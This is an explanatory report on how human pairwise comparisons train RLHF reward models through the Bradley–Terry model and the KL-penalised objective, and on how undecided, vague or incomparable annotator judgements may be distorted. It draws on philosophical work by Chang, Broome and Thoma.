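# Vagueness and indeterminacy in human pairwise comparisons for reward modelling

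## How pairwise choices become a reward model

A reward model is a program that scores any piece of text with a single number, which should track how good people would judge the text to be. To build one, developers show annotators pairs of outputs, usually two responses to the same prompt, and ask which is better. Each of these judgements is a pairwise comparison. Developers then train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, further so that its responses get higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

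The standard method assumes that for any two responses, an annotator thinks either that one is better or that the two are exactly equal. Often the annotator thinks neither. An annotator may find one response kinder and the other more useful, and have no exact rate for trading kindness against usefulness. Another may have no opinion at all. This report uses the neutral term "undecided comparisons" for all such cases. When the form requires a choice, the annotator still picks a response, and that choice enters the training data. Its effect on the reward model depends on the arithmetic that turns choices into scores.

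### The pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model responds to a set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set this pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

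Developers could instead ask annotators to score each response out of ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early and widely copied version of the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But a comparison is only relative, so a response can win because the other was worse, even if both are wrong.

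Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone. For mathematics and code, they now train heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct, and Lambert places most of the recent innovation there. Language models also write preference labels in place of people, and many new projects skip human data because of its cost. Comparisons matter most for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone and style. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. An AI label that names a winner and a loser enters the same calculation as a human one.

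### From choices to scores

In one of Lambert's examples, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Response A is warm. It acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick practice run and a couple of points to get across, and recommends rest. Response B bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. An annotator reads both and picks A.

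In a forced-choice task, the annotator must pick one response and cannot answer "equal" or "cannot decide". The record consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, so it is the same whether the annotator chose at once or after a minute of wavering. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but as Lambert notes, the developers reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model.

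To get from such records to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, the rule becomes:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

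Here, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and adding 5 to every score changes no prediction.

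We can also solve the formula for the reward gap that matches a given choice rate P, which gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose 100 annotators compare the warm and the blunt response. If 60 choose the warm one, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If 90 choose it, the gap is ln(90/10), or 2.20. If they split evenly, the gap is zero.

The sizes of these gaps depend only on how often annotators choose each response, not on how strongly they prefer it. If two responses are identical except for a typing error in one, every annotator may pick the clean one even though nobody thinks the difference matters much. The Bradley–Terry model then fits an infinite gap, because no finite gap yields a probability of 100%. If annotators care a great deal about another pair but split evenly, the gap is zero. A gap of 0.41 fits 60 people who firmly prefer A and 40 who firmly prefer B just as well as it fits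 100 people who each lean slightly towards A and might answer differently on another day.

In practice nobody computes the gaps pair by pair. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss. For each comparison the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.11 if the chosen response scores 2.20 higher than the other, and rises to 2.30 if it scores 2.20 lower.

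Each comparison pushes the reward gap toward the chosen response with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that choice, so less probable choices have more effect. If people choose A 60 times and B 40 times, the gap settles where the model gives A a probability of 0.6, because 60 pushes of 0.4 toward A then cancel 40 pushes of 0.6 toward B. The frequency of choices therefore sets the size of the gap. A pair with only one label has no frequency of its own, so the network in effect pools it with similar pairs, such as other warm replies compared with blunt ones.

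### From scores to a changed language model

The last step trains the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model from before this step. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained only to maximise the score tends to drift into text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, multiplied by β (beta), a number developers choose to set the penalty's strength.

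This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. For a given prompt, the best attainable language model produces each response y with probability:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the same product over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation rearranges the objective so that only one term depends on the new model, the divergence between that model and the distribution on the right-hand side. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is that distribution.

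Z cancels in the probability ratio between any two responses, so training multiplies the reference model's ratio between A and B by exp(gap / β). A large β keeps the new model close to the reference model, and lowering β gives the scores more influence. The table shows the resulting shares of the warm and the blunt response, counting only these two and assuming the reference model produced them equally often.

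| Annotators who choose A | Score gap | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.5 | Share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the language model reproduces the annotators' split. At β = 0.1 a 60% majority becomes near-unanimity, and the model almost never gives the blunt reply that 40 annotators preferred. In the row for an even split, the reward gap is zero, so the model keeps the reference model's ratio of warm to blunt replies, even if that ratio is nine to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the useful values of β vary with the model and the data, but the direction of β's effect is general.

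Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It solves the formula above for the score, puts the result into the Bradley–Terry rule, and keeps the same assumption about annotators.

### What a single score assumes

Using a single number for each option relies on two axioms from decision theory. Completeness means that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent, considering them exactly equally good. Transitivity means that a person who considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also considers A at least as good as C. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) explains that together the axioms place all the options in one ranking, with ties allowed, and that a single utility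 scale determines that ranking.

The converse also holds. Scoring each response with a single number guarantees a complete and transitive ranking. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a reward model that scores two responses has ranked them, even if no annotator could. The ranking also can't contain a cycle, because no set of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The single output therefore builds in both axioms before the model is trained on any comparisons. Annotation forms that require a winner also impose completeness on the data.

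The Bradley–Terry model requires a consistent order and gaps between scores that add up. If 60% of annotators choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, the gap between A and C must be 0.81, and the model predicts that 69% will choose A over C. If 60% instead choose C over A, no scores can match all three results, because the three gaps would each have to be positive and yet add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, even though 60% of annotators preferred one response in each.

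The Bradley–Terry model treats choices as probabilistic, so an annotator who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday does not refute it. Its axioms apply to hidden scores, and the annotator's choices are noisy evidence about those scores. The model can therefore account for inconsistent choices, but it can represent someone with no underlying ranking only as someone who finds the options equal or nearly equal.

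Drago and colleagues point out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1947 utility theorem is the usual justification for a single scale, themselves questioned the completeness axiom. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) extend such doubts to reward models in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They argue that measured preferences may be neither transitive nor comparable with one another as the setting grows more complex, and that preferences can shift while an annotator works through a long series of examples. Their argument is historical and conceptual, and they do not establish how often any of this happens.

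### "Tie" and "can't tell" in 2017

The method originally let annotators decline to pick a winner. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. The annotators, mostly contractors, could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers recorded a preference with all the weight on the chosen clip and a tie with half the weight on each. The loss for a tie is therefore smallest when the two clips' scores are equal. They left "can't tell" responses out of the database.

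The reward model in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also allowed for mistakes. Its predictions included a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The rationale was that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the better clip is. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

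The instructions to contractors help to explain why the undecided answers mattered so little. For several robots, they settled conflicts between criteria in advance. The one-legged "Hopper" was above all supposed to move to the right, and contractors were to consider the height of its centre only if two clips were roughly tied on that. "Tie" was for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" was for clips that the contractor did not understand or found hard to evaluate. In the Atari tasks, contractors were asked to use "can't tell" as little as possible. In the pendulum task, the researchers expected many such answers because the pendulum had swung off the screen. But "hard to evaluate" also covers a pair that an annotator understands and still cannot rank, and the database dropped "can't tell" answers without recording which reason applied.

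## What an undecided comparison can mean

An annotator who answers "can't tell" may have missed something on the screen, may lack a fact, or may understand both options and still be unable to rank them. These cases need different remedies. For example, clearer instructions can reduce careless mistakes, but they don't create a preference in an annotator who has none.

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot that their father died on Tuesday and that they don't know what to do now. Reply A is warm but contains little practical information. It offers condolences, tells the user that there is no right way to feel, and suggests asking a friend to come over. Reply B lists whom to notify, which documents the user will need and which decisions can wait a few weeks, but its tone is cool. An annotator, asked which reply is more helpful, reads both twice, hesitates and picks A.

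### Seven explanations for one hesitation

The annotator may prefer B but have made a mistake, such as skimming it or clicking the wrong button. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt, giving it 1 on a 100-point scale on one occasion and 47 on another. The researchers attributed the 47 to careless reading. Repeating the question exposes most mistakes of this kind, because a person with a clear preference will rarely make the same one twice.

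The annotator may also be undecided because she lacks a fact. If the user's sister is already arranging the funeral, the list in B is of little use tonight and A is better. If the user has to do everything alone, B is better. The annotator has a clear preference in each case but doesn't know which case she is judging, so she could choose if she were told.

People can remain undecided even when they have full information. Wang (2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother as an example in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed, because he would still have to weigh one against the other.

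If the annotator knows everything relevant and still prefers neither reply, she may be indifferent, in which case any improvement to A should make her choose it. Or she may find the replies incomparable, in which case she may still have no preference after a small improvement to A. Some philosophers use "incomparable" more narrowly, to exclude parity, a proposed fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

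A comparison may instead be undecided because the word "helpful" is unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and that a single annotator can waver between these readings. Even someone who has settled on one reading may find that it has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes this vagueness from incomparability. If "helpful" is vague, it may be neither true nor false that reply A is more helpful than reply B, whereas if the replies are incomparable, it is false that A is more helpful, that B is more helpful or that they are equally helpful.

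Researchers can test whether the criterion is causing the indecision by rewording the question. If the annotator immediately picks A when asked which reply is more comforting, and B when asked which better prepares the user for the coming week, she was hesitating either over what "helpful" covers or over how to combine the two qualities. To find out which, the researchers could define "helpful", for example as "leaves the user knowing what to do next", and ask whether she had understood it that way. If she had not, they have replaced the original question without answering it.

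A criterion can also fail to apply at all. If reply A makes no factual claims, the two replies can't be compared for accuracy. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable, and the only remedy is to ask about a criterion that applies to both replies.

People with no opinion often answer anyway, and survey researchers call the result a non-attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same question at different times correlated only weakly on several political issues, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount. Their own clearest example is an annotator who rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They contrast non-attitudes with constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at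 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced in one case and evasive in the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap, and they separate the two by content. Nobody has grounds for a strong view about a greeting, but there are plenty of grounds for one about the replies to the bereaved user. If an annotator's choice between A and B changed from week to week, this scheme would therefore probably label it a constructed preference. But the scheme has no category for incomparability, so it would not distinguish an annotator who has thought hard about grief and picks arbitrarily between A and B from one who made up a view on the spot. Offering "no opinion" as an answer would help, and so would asking about similar pairs, since non-attitudes do not correlate with a person's related attitudes.

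When 100 annotators split 60–40 between options A and B, each may have a firm preference, or they may all be undecided. Asking everyone again distinguishes the two cases. If the annotators are firm, all 100 repeat their answer. If each has a 60% chance of choosing A and answers independently each time, only about 52 do, because the chance of choosing A twice is 0.36 and the chance of choosing B twice is 0.16.

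Annotators can disagree firmly because they interpret the wording differently. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, so Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks cannot detect these differences in interpretation. They recommend interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups. Developers might personalise the model if annotators differ in their values, but should rewrite the question if annotators only read it differently.

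| Explanation | What the annotator's position is | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | Prefers B but misread or misclicked | Repeat the question | She mostly chooses B |
| Missing fact | Would prefer A or B if she knew more | Supply the fact | She chooses firmly |
| Indifference | Holds A and B exactly equal | Improve A slightly | She chooses the improved A |
| Incomparability | Has no exact rate for trading warmth against information | Improve A slightly | She may still prefer neither |
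| Vague criterion | Unsure what "helpful" covers | Reword or define the criterion | She chooses firmly under a definition she accepts |
| No opinion | Answers because the form requires it | Repeat the question and offer "no opinion" | Her answers vary, or she takes the way out |
| Disagreement | Holds a firm view that others reject | Analyse each annotator separately | Each is consistent, but they differ |

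Repeating a comparison catches slips, but a person's answers can vary for several reasons. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) distinguish three reasons in moral comparisons, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. With response noise, answers vary more when the person values the options about equally. With preference noise, the weights a person gives to different considerations vary. Some people also change their approach partway through, for instance by simplifying their rule after the first few dilemmas to save effort.

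An annotator who picks A, the warmer reply, in six out of ten repeats may be making random errors about a near-tie, or she may care more about warmth on those six occasions. Repeating a single pair can't show which. Giving her several pairs in one sitting, each with a warm reply and an informative one, might show it, because if her mood favours warmth she should prefer the warm reply in most of them.

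### The small-improvement argument

Indifference and incomparability are hard to tell apart by asking, because in both cases the annotator will say that neither reply is better. The small-improvement argument is meant to distinguish them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

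Let A+ be reply A with one more sentence, which gives the number of a bereavement helpline. Adapted from the version that Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The annotator prefers neither A nor B.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. So she does not hold A and B to be equal. If she did, she could substitute B for A in any comparison, and because she prefers A+ to A, she would have to prefer A+ to B.
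5. So she neither prefers one reply nor is indifferent, and her preferences violate completeness.

Every step must use the same criterion, here helpfulness to this user. If A+ were reply A plus a shopping voucher for the annotator, she might prefer it for reasons unrelated to the original comparison.

The usual objection to the first premise is that the annotator is merely uncertain. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, attributes this view to Donald Regan, who holds that a fully rational person could never be justified in making all three judgements and should conclude only that she doesn't know how the options compare. One reply may well be better even though the annotator can't tell which.

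Chang answers that a person's own judgement settles some questions. If you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find neither tastier, there is no further fact about which tastes better to you right now. You may still find neither tastier after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. For questions that a person's own judgement doesn't settle, she argues that we need only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence to act on given what is at stake. You can be practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights without going back to check, and you can likewise be practically certain that two options are not equal and that neither is better.

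The dessert reply doesn't apply well to most annotation. The annotator would have that authority if the form asked which response she would rather receive herself, but it asks which is more helpful to a stranger, and she can be wrong about that. She can still have practical certainty, although a critic can say that this only describes her confidence and doesn't settle whether one response is in fact better.

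Uncertainty does not easily explain the third premise, however. Suppose the annotator thinks it equally likely that a relative is arranging the funeral and that nobody is. If a relative is, she would give A 8 points out of 10 and B 4. If nobody is, she would give the reverse, so each reply averages 6. If the helpline number adds half a point in both cases, A+ averages 6.5 and she should choose it over B. The same calculation works if she is unsure how much warmth matters but can put probabilities on the possible answers. If she can't, she has no exact overall score for either reply, whether or not the replies have exact values.

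Another objection is that the annotator can't notice such a small improvement. If she overlooks the helpline number, the second premise fails. Chang's remedy is to make the improvement bigger, with two dollops of cream and a pinch of cinnamon on the pie. In the chatbot example, A+ could also offer to draft a message to relatives. But if A+ contained everything in B, almost anyone would prefer it to B, including an annotator who found A and B incomparable. The improvement has to be large enough that she chooses A+ over A every time, but not so large that it outweighs the differences between A and B. If her range of hesitation is narrower than the smallest improvement she can notice, the test won't detect it.

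An annotator can easily see that A+ is better than A, because the two differ by one sentence, but she can miss the improvement when comparing A+ with B, which differs from it in almost everything. An annotator who is in fact indifferent between A and B might therefore fail to favour A+ over B on a single trial. Over many trials she should choose A+ more than half the time. But distinguishing a 55% rate from an even split takes about 800 judgements at the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, and no annotator will judge the same pair 800 times without being influenced by her earlier answers.

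Vagueness raises a different problem for the first and third premises. Even if the annotator notices every detail, it may be indeterminate whether A+ is more helpful than B. "A+ is not more helpful than B" is then neither true nor false, so the argument can't use it as a premise. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. A persistent lack of preference between A+ and B is still evidence that A and B are not clearly equal, whether the explanation is incomparability or vagueness. If A and B were clearly equal, A+ would clearly be better than B.

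The fourth step also relies on transitivity, and Raleigh shows that a defender of completeness can reject transitivity instead. If completeness holds, an annotator who prefers neither A nor B must be indifferent between them. She then prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, but does not prefer A+ to B, which violates transitivity. The three judgements are incompatible with the two axioms together, but they don't show which axiom to drop. The choice hardly matters for a reward model, because no three scores can make A equal to B, A+ higher than A, and A+ no higher than B.

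### Why one forced choice cannot separate the explanations

The original record shows only that the annotator chose A over B, and all seven explanations are consistent with it. She may have preferred B and misclicked, or guessed that a relative was arranging the funeral. She may have been indifferent, found the replies incomparable or had no opinion, and picked A because she had to pick one. She may have read "helpful" as "comforting" when she chose. Or she may have been sure she preferred A, while the next annotator was just as sure of B.

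Economists often infer preferences from choices, and completeness makes this inference simple. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that if preferences are complete, a person who selects x from x and y likes x at least as much as y. Without that assumption, the selection does not show this, because an undecided person who is forced to choose will also select one of them.

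Several linked choices carry more information than a single choice. Suppose the annotator picks A over B, then A+ over A, and then B over A+. If she were indifferent between A and B and her preferences were transitive, she would have picked A+ in the last comparison. Unless she made a mistake, her choice of B is evidence against indifference. Choosing A+ would have been much less informative, because an indifferent annotator would choose it, but one who finds A+ and B incomparable might also choose it, since she has to pick something.

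Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by a person's choices. To do so, they relax the weak axiom of revealed preference, the standard rule that a person's choices should be consistent across different sets of options. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies their method to choices that vary at random, where an observer can easily mistake indecisiveness for indifference.

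Developers rarely collect the data for such tests. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because the same annotators had rated similar prompts more than once. More widely used preference datasets lack repeated or reworded items, and the same person seldom rates the same output twice.

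## Three philosophical accounts of undecided comparisons

Linked choices can show that an annotator neither prefers one reply nor considers the two equal, but they don't show how the replies actually compare. Suppose she knows everything relevant about the bereaved user and still can't say whether the warm reply A or the informative reply B is more helpful. Adding a helpline number to A doesn't settle the question. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, classifies the possible responses to such cases. Epistemicists think that either one reply is more helpful or the two are equally helpful, but we don't know which. Others think that "more helpful" is vague and that this pair is a borderline case. Chang herself thinks that the replies may be on a par, a fourth relation besides more, less and equally helpful.

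### There is an answer that nobody knows

*The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) describes epistemicism about vagueness as the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, "more helpful" works like "longer". One stick is longer than another, or they are equally long, whether or not anyone measures them. Even an annotator who had every fact about the user may not know exactly where "more helpful" begins to apply. If reply B gained one useful detail at a time, some detail would make it more helpful than A, and no amount of study would reveal which one.

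In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) defend a principle that this account needs. The principle, which they call Comparability, is that if we can assess two things for some quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. This amounts to completeness for every comparative in ordinary language, from "taller" to "better". The principle does not apply to the heights of the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two, because a number has no height. The word must also keep the same meaning throughout. A seminar and Fifth Avenue are both long, but in different senses, so the principle does not apply to them either. Likewise, an annotator who reads "helpful" as "comforting" for A and as "informative" for B has not found a counterexample.

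Dorr and colleagues argue partly from inferences that seem valid whatever the subject. If someone invents the word "glof" and truthfully tells you that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, you can conclude that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. This example supports transitivity, and they argue that we need Comparability to explain why several other patterns of inference seem just as good.

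Some of their arguments start from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. This principle creates a problem for anyone who takes the small-improvement argument at face value. Suppose that B is neither better nor worse than A or than A+, the version with the helpline number. If a standard for good replies fell between A and A+, so that A+ just met it and A just missed it, then B would be better than A if it met the standard and worse than A+ if it didn't. Either result contradicts the supposition, so no standard could fall between A and A+, even though A+ is the better reply. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintain that incomparability is possible.

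Many people find the sharp boundary hard to believe. In a later chapter, Chang asks whether there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary makes a career in banking better than one in interior design. She allows that such precision might hold for baldness, but doubts that it holds for the value of a career. Her doubt applies to epistemicism and not to Comparability itself, because someone who thinks that "better" is vague can also accept Comparability.

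### "Better" is vague

John Broome defends this second account in Andersson and Herlitz's volume *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He treats a vague word as having many possible precise meanings, called sharpenings. One sharpening of "more helpful" might weight warmth at exactly 40% and information at 60%. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and borderline if it is true on some and false on others. On each weighting, A scores higher, B scores higher or they tie, so it is definitely true that one of these three relations holds, although it may not be definite which one.

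To see whether vagueness leaves room for other kinds of undecided comparison, Broome holds one option fixed and varies the other. For example, reply A could stay the same while versions of reply B range from a single useful tip to a complete guide, each better than the one before. A is definitely more helpful than the worst version of B, and the best version of B is definitely more helpful than A. In the middle of the range, neither reply is definitely more helpful and they are not definitely equal. These middle cases might all be borderline. Or they might include a core where "A is more helpful", "B is more helpful" and "they are equally helpful" are all definitely false. Broome calls the second possibility "hard incommensurateness", and it covers both strict incomparability and Chang's parity.

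In the 1990s he proposed the collapsing principle to exclude such a core. If it is definitely false that X is better than Y, and not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The thought is that Y has the higher standing of the two, and it would be puzzling if that were not enough to make it better. Applied to the line of replies, the argument runs as follows:

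1. Suppose that a version B1 lies in the core. Then A is definitely not better than B1.
2. "Better than A" is vague, so somewhere above the core there is a version B2 that is a borderline case of being better than A.
3. B2 is better than B1, so A is definitely not better than B2 either.
4. It is therefore definitely false that A is better than B2, but not definitely false that B2 is better than A. By the collapsing principle, B2 is definitely better than A.
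5. This contradicts step 2, so if "better than A" has borderline cases, there is no core.

The only remaining possibility is that "better than A" and "worse than A" are borderline for exactly the same versions of B. This is consistent with the principle, because neither claim is definitely false for those versions.

Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, because of a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. Elson prefers to spend his holidays in large countries and has no other preference between countries. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France may be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But France is definitely better than Ireland only if it is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies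 that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

Broome replies that Elson's preference is contrived, and that the example contains no strict incomparability because the countries that are definitely neither better nor worse than France are equally good. Other philosophers have weakened the principle so that Y is definitely either better than X or equal to it. Elson's example does not refute this version, which still excludes the core, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. He now counts the original principle as only some evidence for his view.

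Broome also argues that as the versions of B improve, their standing against A should improve too. Vagueness explains how, because a better version beats A on more sharpenings. In a core of strict incomparability, every version has the same standing, definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to A, even though some versions are better than others. Broome concedes that some other mechanism might supply the gradation. Chang objects that we can't assume every option belongs to a series of steadily improving versions, because one more detail may bring in a new consideration or spoil the whole, as an eleventh item on a list might overwhelm someone in grief.

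### The options are on a par

If two things are on a par, they differ in value, but the difference favours neither. They are therefore not equal, and a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. They are still comparable, because a positive relation holds between them.

Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that such pairs are comparable. Andersson and Herlitz outline it with a novelist and a poet, but it works equally well with the two replies, A and B, where neither is more helpful and the two are not equal. If we remove details from B one at a time until only a trivial tip remains, that version is clearly less helpful than A and therefore comparable with it. We then put the details back one by one. Chang holds that, between two very different things, one small change in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, A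 is comparable with every version of B, including the original. Since none of the three usual relations holds between A and the original B, there must be a fourth relation.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that the argument relies illicitly on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang replies that "comparable" can't be vague unless at least one of the relations that make up comparability is vague too. She adds that her claim about small changes holds only for certain pairs, such as Mozart and Michelangelo, and invites readers to consider those cases for themselves. Someone who doesn't share her intuition about those pairs has little other reason to accept the claim.

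Chang's case against vagueness starts with a difference in which questions we can settle by decree. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing more to find out. But if we can't rank a career in banking against one in interior design, declaring banking better leaves the question open. Some defenders of vagueness attribute this to anxiety about important choices. Chang responds with the example of a teacher who can't decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The choice has almost no consequences, yet declaring one painting more beautiful still doesn't settle how they compare.

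A decree may not settle whether Statham is bald, contrary to what Chang suggests. On Broome's account, deciding that he counts as bald amounts to adopting a more precise word, and he remains a borderline case in the old sense. Perhaps we lose interest in the old question when it concerns hair, but not when it concerns careers.

Broome answers Chang by considering a series of choices. Suppose someone chooses A over B+ on Monday, where B+ is reply B with useful phone numbers added. On Tuesday she chooses plain B over A. She has ended up with B when she could have had B+, which is definitely better. If "better" is vague, then on every sharpening either B+ is better than A or A is better than B. One of her two choices was therefore definitely a mistake, even if it is unsettled which, and that explains the bad result. If the replies are strictly incomparable or on a par, each choice was permissible,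 and nothing explains the bad result.

Chang thinks nothing need have gone wrong. When options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them, which gives her a new reason to choose it. She can also "drift", choosing for reasons she already had without committing to anything. In Chang's view, this freedom lets people change direction in life, even if they lose something by doing so. Broome grants that a commitment might create a new value, but points out that the person may drift instead, or may still be unable to rank the options even after counting the new value.

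Chang's defence is plausible for careers, where the person is deciding how to live. It is less plausible for an annotator judging what would help a stranger, because committing herself to warmth gives the bereaved user no new reason to want a warm reply.

### What follows for collecting comparisons

More information should settle a case of ordinary ignorance. But an epistemicist about vagueness expects some doubt to remain even when the annotator has every fact, and adding annotators may not help if none of them can see the boundary. On the other two accounts, a fully informed annotator may hesitate without having missed anything. Broome's account gives a developer reason to record the pair as borderline. On Chang's account, "on a par" is a correct answer, and a form that offers only A, B and "equal" leaves it out.

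Developers often try to remove hesitation with more precise instructions, such as telling annotators to put information before warmth. For an epistemicist, at most one precise ranking matches what "more helpful" already means, and the new rule may produce the wrong one. On the vagueness account, all admissible sharpenings are equally faithful to the term, so developers may pick any of them, provided they apply it to every pair. They should not then present the result as a discovery about helpfulness. If the replies are on a par, any rule that ranks one above the other misdescribes them. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that even giving each option an interval of values is incompatible with parity.

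The accounts also differ on whether a choice can create a preference. For an epistemicist, picking A does not make A more helpful. On Chang's account, a forced choice might give the annotator a new reason if she commits to A, or might change nothing if she only drifts into it. Broome's simpler explanation is that people tend to stick to intentions they have formed, so someone who picked A arbitrarily may keep picking it. An annotator's repeating her answer a week later is therefore weak evidence that she had a preference before the first question.

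A developer might also find the Monday and Tuesday choices in the same annotator's records. On Broome's account, one of them is a mistake, but he denies that it must be the second, because the annotator may have been trying to correct the first. Deleting the later record would therefore be arbitrary. If Chang is right and the annotator was choosing for herself, neither choice has to be a mistake.

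### Why rationality does not fill the gap

Developers might hope to avoid this dispute by asking what annotators would prefer if they were fully rational. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, requires complete and transitive preferences, so a fully rational annotator would rank every pair. Some economists treat consumers this way, in an approach called preference purification. They replace a person's inconsistent choices with the consistent preferences she supposedly ought to have, and use those to measure her welfare. They aim to correct her mistakes without overriding her own view of what is good for her.

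Thoma argues that this commits a "precision fallacy". She grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires precise preferences. But a person may be able to make their preferences precise in several ways, with nothing in the theory or their existing attitudes to favour one of them. Until they do so, their welfare, meaning what is good for them by their own lights, may be indeterminate.

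In one of her examples, a person looking for a flat cares about size, the commute and closeness to nature, but has no exact rate for trading one against another.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If she prefers whichever flat is better on more criteria, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. These preferences form a cycle, so expected utility theory requires her to change at least one of them. Reversing the first makes C the best option, reversing the second makes D the best, and reversing the third makes E the best. The theory does not specify which preference to change, and her attitudes may not settle it either.

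A single vague desire can cause the same problem. Suppose someone wants a tasteful flat and looks at a long series of flats, ordered from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, each differing from the next only in a detail such as one ornate door handle. She may be indifferent between each flat and the next but still prefer the last to the first, which violates transitivity. To restore transitivity, she must draw a line between two consecutive flats that she regards as equally tasteful.

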